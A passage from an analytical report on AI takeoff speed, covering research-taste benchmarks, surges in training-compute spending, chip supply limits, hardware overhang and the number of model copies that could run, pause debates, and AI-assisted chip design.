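The problems were also much easier to work on than frontier research, because they had clear, quick scores and needed only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The budget covered experiments run one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. A lab running thousands of experiments in parallel might gain more or less than that.

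None of the 540 official submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. Most combined or adapted known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new ideas either, so the result is as much evidence about the problems as about the models. But it leaves open whether AI can invent something as important as the Transformer or can only tune and combine existing methods.

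*TasteVal* also gave the models their problems, while real researchers have to choose their own. AI seems to be weaker at choosing problems. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time about which of two AI safety proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that human researchers later published. The models did reasonably well at finding the broad directions people were pursuing, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so an AI with better judgment than people could score badly on them.

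Neither *TasteVal* nor METR's assessment tested whether AI researchers can keep improving frontier models when a lab's total compute stays fixed. METR studied real frontier research at a company whose compute was growing. *TasteVal* fixed the compute, but only at the scale of a single chip, so nobody had to check whether a method that works in a small run also works in a large one.

Still, *TasteVal* makes a large difference to projections that assume its trend will carry over. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, improving research taste can be enough for progress to accelerate indefinitely. Using the trend measured in *TasteVal* raised the probability of this from 51% to 88% and brought the median date for superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

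They also added their trend to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which had put AI progress below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. With the trend added, progress passes the threshold under most of the plausible assumptions about returns to research if AI runs the lab entirely. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress passes the threshold under only about half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

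## Can a surge of spending make training compute jump?

A developer that wants a much larger training run can buy or rent more chips at today's prices, or reassign chips it already has from other work. Budgets can change much faster than chip designs, so this is the simplest way for training compute to jump while price-performance improves steadily.

### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for its estimate that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With price-performance growing 49% a year, the share of this growth that comes from cheaper hardware, on a log scale, is

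ln(1.49) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.25

or between 22% and 29% across the interval. Six years of cheaper chips at that rate would have made training runs about 11 times as large. The actual increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI.

Most of the remaining growth in training compute comes from developers spending more money on more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a large run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a log scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. Faster chips usually cost more, so their share doesn't measure the contribution of better price-performance, although the two are about the same.

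Longer training runs can't make compute jump suddenly, because a run that lasts three times as long also finishes later. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

The leading labs have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year. The five best-equipped labs together probably had less than half, so a surge of spending could draw on the rest.

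### How large could a single run be?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five labs had in December 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100s. OpenAI had 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Some of these estimates could be off by more than half.

Suppose a lab trains a model for 100 days and gets 40% of its chips' peak speed. With chips equal to N H100s, it can perform

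N × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ N × 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The largest training run of known size, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares it with what various groups of chips could have done at the end of 2025.

| Chips used for one run | Size of run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Years of growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's chips | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6-fold | 1.1 |
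| All of OpenAI's chips | 6 × 10²⁷ | 12-fold | 1.5 |
| All five labs' chips | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 42-fold | 2.3 |
| All AI chips in operation (about 16 million H100s) | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 111-fold | 2.9 |

Grok 4 came out in the middle of 2025, so each gain includes about half a year of ordinary growth. Labs may also have done larger training runs without disclosing their size, which would make the possible jumps smaller.

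In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that stopped its experiments and put all its research chips into one run could train a much larger model without buying more chips. But it would also stop learning how to train the next model, so this is a poor strategy for a lab that expects to keep competing.

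Taking the other half of the chips away from customers would double training compute again, but it would be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year by May 2026, so a 100-day shutdown of its products would have cost about $12 billion in sales, plus any losses from customers who left. A lab could get part of the gain by cutting off only its free users. The chips would also need fast enough links between them, and chips spread across many sites are hard to combine. One large site can avoid that problem. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, almost as much as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

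Merging all five labs' fleets would give the largest lab 3.5 times as much compute as it had alone, and Anthropic about five times as much. Some compute already moves between labs through rental deals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. That was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025, but Colossus 1 added only about a quarter to the compute it had at the end of that year.

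A training run on all five labs' chips would also be about the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulated H100s start to lose substantial speed. Newer chips and links raise that threshold, but adding up everyone's chips overstates the gain from pooling them.

None of these jumps is close to a ten-year discontinuity, which would take a ten-million-fold increase at the recent rate of growth. But they could still matter for takeoff, because a 42-fold jump covers about two fifths, on a log scale, of Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between partial and full automation of cognitive tasks, in little more than the time one training run takes.

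### Buying chips when supply is fixed

A lab with a big enough budget could try to outbid everyone else for chips. If OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's chips, getting all of them would have multiplied its compute seven- to tenfold. After that, its compute could not have grown until factories delivered more chips, however much it spent.

Prices would also rise. Suppose a lab has 12% of the world's chips, the supply is fixed for a few months, every chip is up for auction, and the other buyers' total spending stays the same.

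| The lab's budget | Its share of chips | Its compute | Price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as large | 29% | 2.4 times as much | 1.2 times as high |
| 10 times as large | 58% | 4.8 times as much | 2.1 times as high |
| 100 times as large | 93% | 7.8 times as much | 12.9 times as high |

Spending ten times as much buys less than five times the compute, and another tenfold increase adds very little. Real buyers would probably get even less, since long contracts tie up most chips and the chips' owners may refuse to give them up. Epoch AI thought heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause of the rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026.

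New supply is arriving fast, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. A company that received all of them would have gained more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### A government project

A government could bypass the market by ordering companies to pool their chips. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could do if it spent as large a share of GDP on AI as it once spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Apollo-era NASA took 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

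They made two estimates of the largest possible run:

1. Spending $244 billion a year on chips and data centers for three years would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
2. Pooling most of the AI chips in the country by the end of 2027, which they expected to equal 27 million H100s, would allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. Pooling compute would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much, which accounts for about one of the two years.

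The two estimates are close because American companies were already on course to spend roughly $244 billion a year on Nvidia's AI hardware. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers has since grown and is approaching $1 trillion a year, so a budget the size of Apollo's would increase it by only about a quarter. A government that wanted to make training compute jump would get more from taking control of existing chips than from buying its own, unless it spent far more than Apollo's budget.

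The project would also need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity to do the training run in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible, because power plant developers had already planned enough new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to direct it to the project. Their estimate leaves out the project's effect on chip prices and the possibility that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would both motivate the project and cut off its chip supply. Money also can't replace all the trial runs that AI developers use to find problems before a large run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected, even though it was a much smaller step up in compute.

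### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have predicted both surges and slowdowns in AI spending since 2018. That year, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At the earlier pace of one doubling every two years, it would have grown about sixfold. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

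OpenAI thought the trend of growth in training compute could continue for several more years. The hardware for the largest training runs had cost only millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies could also move chips to training from serving users, which accounted for most neural network computing.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates how long spending on AI experiments could keep growing. AlphaGo Zero probably cost about $10 million. The US government might pay up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, for one experiment, which is 20,000 times as much. Since the cost was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even the government would reach its limit in five or six years. A company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit in about four.

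*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concluded from later data that the old trend had to break within two or three years, and might already have done so. If the trend had continued, a single training run would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021, $13 billion by May 2023 and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. By the end of 2025, it would also have needed every GPU in every data center for three years.

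Cheaper chips barely changed this result. If the compute a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the date when a training run cost more than US GDP would have moved by only eleven months.

OpenAI's trend did break, since continuing it to October 2024 would have required a training run of about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 300 times the compute used for that year's leading models. The trend also depended partly on which systems OpenAI happened to count. Epoch AI found that two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much compute that including them made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

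Still, the slowdown was much milder than Lohn and Musser's paper suggested. They expected developers to turn toward better algorithms and specialized applications instead of simply scaling up. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept increasing training compute about fivefold a year, and they kept finding the money to pay for it.

Jones (2020) made the opposite mistake in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, which argued that companies could already afford far larger models than anyone had built. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment. A model 100 times as large would cost $1 billion or less, and Jones worried that several companies would start building one within months. Chip supply might have been a problem, because GPT-3's training needed about 1% of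 the data-center chips Nvidia sold in a quarter. A hundredfold increase would have needed a whole quarter's sales for each company that tried.

Nobody tried, and nine months later Jones called the post "shrill" and said that convincing people with large budgets to pay for such projects was apparently much harder than he had thought. One commenter had suggested at the time that Google's labs weren't trying because they didn't believe that scaling up simple models would work. GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, but OpenAI trained it two years later rather than within a few months. At fivefold growth a year, an increase of that size takes about two and a half years, so GPT-4 was only slightly ahead of the trend.

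Jones was right that the money was there, however, and ChatGPT's release led companies to start spending it. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since. This surge is the closest thing to a natural experiment, and it produced no obvious jump in the size of the largest training runs. Much of the new hardware went to serving users and to companies that were catching up. Developers have disclosed little about their largest runs since early 2025, though, so a more recent jump might not show up in the data.

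### Why investors might go step by step

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, even if they could afford it. Nobody knows how much money a model will make before it exists, and a mistake at that scale would be ruinous. Investors will therefore pay for perhaps ten times as much compute, then wait to see whether the resulting products justify the expense before deciding on the next step. Each tenfold increase also takes about a year longer than the last, because larger projects need new data centers and eventually new factories.

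In GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI built to study AI investment, the best policy is instead to invest $25 trillion right away, close to a quarter of what the world produces in a year. Epoch AI itself calls this result dubious, partly because GATE largely leaves out the delays and the uncertainty about returns that make investors cautious. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

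The argument for steps is plausible, but a tenfold step taken all at once is still large, equal to 1.4 years of growth in training compute. The wait between steps also depends on how long it takes investors to see returns, and they now find out quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. An investor who sees revenue triple in three months may not want to wait another year before paying for more chips.

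So far, spending has sped up. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and Epoch AI expected longer projects to slow that pace. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly raised its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The cloud companies that own most of the chips have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits.

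Investors' caution makes a spending surge by a private company less likely, but a government that believed it was in a race might spend heavily without waiting for returns.

### When spending stops rising

Budgets can't grow threefold a year for long. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forecast, Vladimir Nesov estimated that the raw speed of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. On these estimates, training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until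 about 2050.

The steady-hardware argument is strongest in this case, because price-performance would set the pace almost by itself. The exact pace is debatable. Smaller profit margins at Nvidia could cut the cost of a training system by up to 60%, but Nesov calculated that this would save less than three of the 22 years. A commenter who started from the supply of chips instead of their price expected compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year, partly because factories would keep expanding. Nesov then allowed for some growth in spending and brought the date forward to about 2045. Compute could also grow more slowly than forecast. If buyers stop increasing their spending on chips, chip companies may stop increasing their spending on research, and price-performance could then improve more slowly too.

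Growth in the world's total stock of chips would slow less abruptly than growth in the largest training system, because companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they have. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, and annual spending on chips then stays flat while their performance per dollar rises 49% a year. If nobody retires old chips, the stock grows 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. A lab could still grow its largest training run faster than that for a while by using a larger share of its chips for training.

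Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. The two labs would then have few of other companies' chips left to take over. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

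The possible jump shrinks as the two companies' share of the world's chips grows. Taking over the rest could multiply their compute fivefold if they started with 20%, but could increase it by only 25% if they started with 80%.

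## What happens if powerful AI arrives when spare hardware is waiting?

A hardware overhang exists when more computing power is available than AI systems are using. A new system can use the spare hardware at once, so steady progress in chips can't prevent a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

People use the term "hardware overhang" in two main ways. Bostrom uses it for a situation where, by the time someone writes the software for human-level AI, there are already enough chips to run a huge number of copies. In debates about pausing AI, it usually means that chips keep improving while rules hold AI development back, so developers can train much larger models as soon as the pause ends. Unspent money can have a similar effect, but developers still have to buy the chips.

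### One training run, hundreds of thousands of copies

An overhang in Bostrom's sense comes almost automatically with today's methods, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

writing one token ≈ 2 × N operations

The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. In training, the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations. In the time the training run took, the same chips could therefore write

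6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 × 10¹³ tokens in 100 days. Whatever the model's size, the same chips could then write 6 × 10¹³ tokens in the next 100 days, or about 6.9 million a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, that is enough for about 700,000 copies. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 2.9 million people with 40-hour weeks.

| Training tokens | Length of training run | Speed of each copy | Number of copies |
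|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | 100 days | 10 tokens a second | 700,000 |
| 2 × 10¹³ | 100 days | 50 tokens a second | 140,000 |
| 2 × 10¹³ | 200 days | 10 tokens a second | 350,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 days | 10 tokens a second | 3.5 million |

A longer run means fewer copies because the developer needs fewer chips to finish it.

The number of copies a developer can run tends to grow with each generation of models. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* pointed out that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train, but only three times as much to run. To train it in the same time, the developer needs nine times the computing power, which can then run three times as many copies.

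These figures assume that chips are as efficient at generating text as at training a model, but they are usually less efficient because memory bandwidth limits them. Copies also use computing power to read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses real tests to correct its estimates for both. It considers Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

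| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million |

The longest requests cut output fortyfold compared with the shortest. That would reduce the 700,000 copies in the earlier example to about 17,000. But Epoch AI assumes that every request is processed from scratch, and an agent that keeps earlier text in memory doesn't have to process it all again.

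Frontier models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and no developer controls all of these chips. But even the bottom row represents a very large workforce, so a shortage of copies is unlikely to slow a takeoff.

### Copies usually replace slightly worse software

Having many copies of an AI doesn't by itself make progress sudden. AI Impacts points out that almost every product, and especially software, takes much less effort to reproduce than to develop. If easy copying caused jumps in progress, we would see them everywhere. AI Impacts thinks we don't because a new product usually replaces a slightly worse one that also had many copies. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers, but most of them already had one that was nearly as good.

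Suppose a lab's chips run 700,000 copies of its old model, and the new model gets 10% more done with the same computing power. Switching to the new model raises total output by 10%, the same relative gain as for a single copy. If the new model gets ten times as much done, total output rises tenfold. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump but probably can't create one.

This argument is weaker if abilities have thresholds. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, getting 99% of steps right instead of 95% raises the success rate from 0.6% to 37%. If 700,000 copies each try one such task a day, they finish about 256,000 a day instead of about 4,000.

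AI Impacts also grants that if somebody had written human-level AI at the time of its review, it would have spread quickly, because it would have been far better than anything else existing computers could run. Shulman and Sandberg had this case in mind, in which hardware accumulates while researchers look for a missing idea. It seems less likely now, since the chips that would run human-level AI already run models that do some of the same work.

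A more specific version of the argument is that searching for a good AI design probably takes more computing than training one, which takes more than running it. Developers should therefore have far more hardware than they need to run the design by the time they find it. AI Impacts gives the same reply, that the new system would replace something only slightly worse, but it is less confident here and allows that it may have missed a stronger form of the argument.

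The first AI able to replace a researcher might replace people as well as earlier software. Because the AI could be copied and people can't, a lab could go from a thousand researchers with good AI assistants to hundreds of thousands of researchers almost as soon as it had the model. The size of the effect would depend on how good the assistants already were and how much computing each artificial researcher needed.

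### Other technologies after a pause

Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. If chips keep improving, developers might catch up very quickly afterwards. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and summarized the answer as "No".

Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, from AI Impacts' case studies and a database of costs and production, for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause needed an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from a better input (for AI, this would be faster chips).

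Land speed records came closest to catching up with their earlier trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War. Drivers set no new records until 1947 and made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they didn't quite return to the prewar trend, and another pause followed. Few people were investing much money in these cars, so if the technology had been more important, people might have adopted jet engines earlier and progress might have been smoother.

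Progress in optical cables fits the shape of the graph better, but it paused because of the technology itself. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth took three changes at once, while most other transitions took one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as designers exhausted one design and moved to the next.

Prohibition seems like a better test, because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general kept improving. Heninger couldn't find good data on production costs, but Americans drank less just after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

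Readers also suggested the naval treaties between the world wars. Countries agreed to limit their warships while aircraft kept improving, and the US Navy then grew enormously during the Second World War. Heninger found some sign of overhang for the US Navy, but the data were too unreliable to settle the question. The size of a navy also depends mostly on how threatened a country feels.

Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up growth might be rare:

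- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists replaced it with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.
- A ban drives away investors and talent. Investors may return quickly, but people who have chosen other careers may not.
- The input may stop improving as fast. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, while AI is a major part of the market for GPUs and the whole market for Google's TPUs.

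He concludes that, if the ban ended at all, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, but he still thinks an overhang is plausible enough to worry about.

Few technologies have ever been in this position, which requires that something outside the technology stops progress, an important input keeps improving, and the restriction then ends. Heninger doesn't report how many of the several hundred graphs met all three conditions, and the one that came closest did show a burst of growth. The search is therefore good evidence that such pauses are rare, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after one.

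### Would chips keep improving during a pause?

The main objection to Heninger's conclusion is that AI may depend on an input that keeps improving even if AI development pauses. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* supports that conclusion, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for every input to AI progress. Companies would invest less in chips, factories, research and software tools, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't make up for all of it after the pause.

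One reader replied that companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and that governments would probably restrict only the largest training runs. In that case hardware and algorithms would keep improving. The second column below shows the reader's estimate of what a developer could do after three years, assuming each year brings a new generation of chips four times as good as the last. The third column uses recent estimates of improvement, 49% a year for chips and threefold a year for algorithms, and keeps the reader's assumption that spending doubles each year.

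| What keeps growing for three years | Reader's estimate | At recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 64-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Chips and algorithms | 4,096-fold | 89-fold |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | about 33,000-fold | about 710-fold |

Better chips alone would increase training compute by only about as much as nine months of growth at the recent pace of fivefold a year. A large jump therefore also requires algorithms to keep improving and budgets to keep growing. Such progress is more plausible under a cap on large training runs than under a ban on AI research, but a cap would still slow the discovery of methods that only help at large scale.

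How much chip companies would slow down depends on what the pause covers. Most AI chips are used to serve users or are outside the leading labs, so a cap on the largest training runs would leave most of the demand in place, at least at first. A pause that also stopped people from using AI would hit chip companies much harder, and sales of chips for video games could no longer make up for the loss.

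Developers would also lack practice. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman expects the result of a pause to fall between two extremes. Progress might leap to where it would have been anyway, or it might resume at the old rate, with everything delayed by the length of the pause. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, because each large run exposes problems that the next can avoid. AI progress also brings in revenue, investors, talent and data, which help with the next model.

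Even a large overhang matters only if the restriction fails or ends suddenly. That could happen if a law expired, a court struck it down, or a government feared a rival was getting ahead. Stein-Perlman suggests gradually raising a ceiling on training compute, so that developers use the better hardware in steps.

### Should developers use up the overhang early?

Some people argue from overhang to the conclusion that AI should come sooner. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, set out the best version of this argument they could, though neither fully accepts it:

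1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer because it gives people time to study powerful systems and respond to them.
2. Such a takeoff is more likely if it starts soon. There may be less of an overhang now than later, and only a few companies need to coordinate.
3. Time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because safety researchers learn more from powerful models and governments usually respond to problems they can see.
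4. It may therefore be worth giving up some time now to have more time during takeoff.

Hadshar and Lintz wrote, as an interpretation of OpenAI's strategy, that the leading lab might then want to train the largest model it can, so that nobody can make a sudden leap later. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

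Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of AI progress comes from hardware. Suppose that during a pause of t months only hardware keeps improving, that it normally contributes a share h of progress, and that developers catch up on the hardware part at once. Then:

time gained before takeoff = t

time lost during takeoff = h × t

One reader guessed that algorithms matter about as much as hardware, which makes h one half. A six-month pause would then gain six months now and lose three later, so it would be a net loss if a month during takeoff were worth more than two months before it. But in Davidson's breakdown, cheaper hardware contributed only about a tenth of the growth in effective compute. With h at 0.1, the pause would lose less than three weeks, and it would be a net loss only if a month during takeoff were worth more than ten earlier months. Another reader guessed that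 time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for safety research, so the argument against pausing can still hold, but only barely.

Others doubt that companies have much choice about how fast takeoff is. A fast takeoff may follow from how AI works, in which case developing powerful AI earlier would bring the danger closer without slowing the takeoff.

OpenAI's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with its plans to build more chips. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, critics objected that this would enlarge the overhang he had said he wanted to avoid. Reaching takeoff sooner doesn't necessarily make it slower. For example, if a century of progress in every technology happened overnight, the world would have both powerful AI and an enormous supply of chips the next morning. If chips are the main constraint on AI, someone who wants a slow takeoff should be especially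 reluctant to speed up chip production.

Defenders replied that new chips would go straight into data centers, where developers would use them to train and test slightly better models. On this view, chips are dangerous only if they sit idle or run something much less useful than AI.

This reply works better for unused training capacity than for the capacity to run copies of a new system. If developers put new chips into larger training runs as soon as the chips arrive, they don't build up unused training capacity. But those chips can still run copies of whatever system comes next, so a larger fleet can run more copies even if every chip is already in use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and OpenAI expected to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

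### Does the shortage of 2026 leave any overhang?

By spring 2026, the complaint was too few chips. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that people at several leading labs worried they had not spent enough on compute.

Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that the AI boom has been using up a broader kind of overhang. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designing and producing chips for AI. Huge amounts of text were already digital. Most office work had moved onto computers, so customers could use AI for it without first replacing paper files. Newman reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

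He expects this effect to fade over the next few years, because AI is taking over the capacity that used to make other chips. One analyst he cites forecast that AI would use most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard computer memory, in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. Once AI uses 69%, taking the rest would increase AI's supply of DRAM by only 45%.

Epoch AI estimated that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion generated tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to generate them grew 3.4-fold a year. At the top of that range, demand would exceed the Blackwell chips' capacity for short requests in about a year and a half, and would already be eight times their capacity for the longest requests. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are.

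Such a shortage limits how much training compute can suddenly increase, because no lab can find a large unused supply of chips when labs already compete for every one. But a pause could make a larger increase possible again if it stopped large training runs while companies kept adding chips to serve users.

The shortage does much less to limit the number of copies, because a chip that is busy with one model today can run another tomorrow. A lab would have to cut off paying customers, stop other experiments or outbid another company, and it would do so if the new system were valuable enough. AI Impacts' reply is also strongest here, since most of the chips would already be running a slightly worse model. Developers have a reason to keep chips busy during the shortage, because every idle chip costs them revenue.

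Better software could still create an overhang on chips that are already in full use. If a new method let a model do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, the cluster that ran 700,000 copies could run seven million.

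## Could AI-designed chips break the price trend?

Human engineers produced the past trend in chip prices, and AI now does part of their work. Existing factories can make chips with new designs, so AI that designed much better chips could increase the computing power a dollar buys without waiting for new factories. AI has already made chip design faster, but its improvements to AI chips so far amount to only a few months of progress at the usual rate.

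### From specification to tape-out

A digital chip goes through five stages before a factory starts making it:

1. In specification, architects decide what the chip should do, how fast, and within what limits on size and power.
2. In logic design, engineers write code that describes how data moves through the circuits on each tick of the chip's clock. This is register-transfer level code, or RTL.
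3. In verification, engineers check that the RTL does what the specification requires, mostly by running huge numbers of tests in simulation.
4. In physical layout, software turns the RTL into logic gates, a step known as synthesis, and then engineers and their tools decide where each part goes and how to wire the parts together.
5. At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the factory.

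Verification takes about 60% of engineering time and logic design about 25%, according to the startup ChipAgents, cited in 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese business article on AI in chip design. In a typical two-year project for a complex chip, the two together take 12 to 14 months. If AI did this work ten times as fast, the project would take about 12 months instead of 24, and even if AI did it instantly, the project would still take about 11.

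Logic design suits AI agents because they can change the code, run the tools, read the results and try again. *From Seed to BLOOM* (Fletcher and Karandikar, 2026) presents a system that finds bottlenecks in an open-source processor core and rewrites its RTL to remove them, without human help. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents started from a very simple core and ended with one that scored 12% higher per clock cycle than a published rival. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a group of agents on evenings and weekends and reached tape-out in five weeks, on a manufacturing run shared with other small projects. All of these designs are tiny compared with an AI chip.

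Layout is harder for AI because feedback is slow. 虎嗅网 reports that a change that looks good after synthesis is often no better after layout, and that even intermediate results can take days. A mistake that reaches the factory can delay a chip by months and cost more than ten million dollars. Most of the designs an AI could learn from also belong to chip companies, which keep them private. In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip design software, announced a joint model that would learn to operate Synopsys' tools directly.

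### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google was trying to automate layout well before language models could write RTL. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described the system Google later named AlphaChip. It places a chip's large blocks one at a time and is trained by reinforcement learning to produce layouts with short wires and little crowding. After training on earlier chips, it could lay out a new section in under six hours, and its developers reported that the results matched or beat human layouts.

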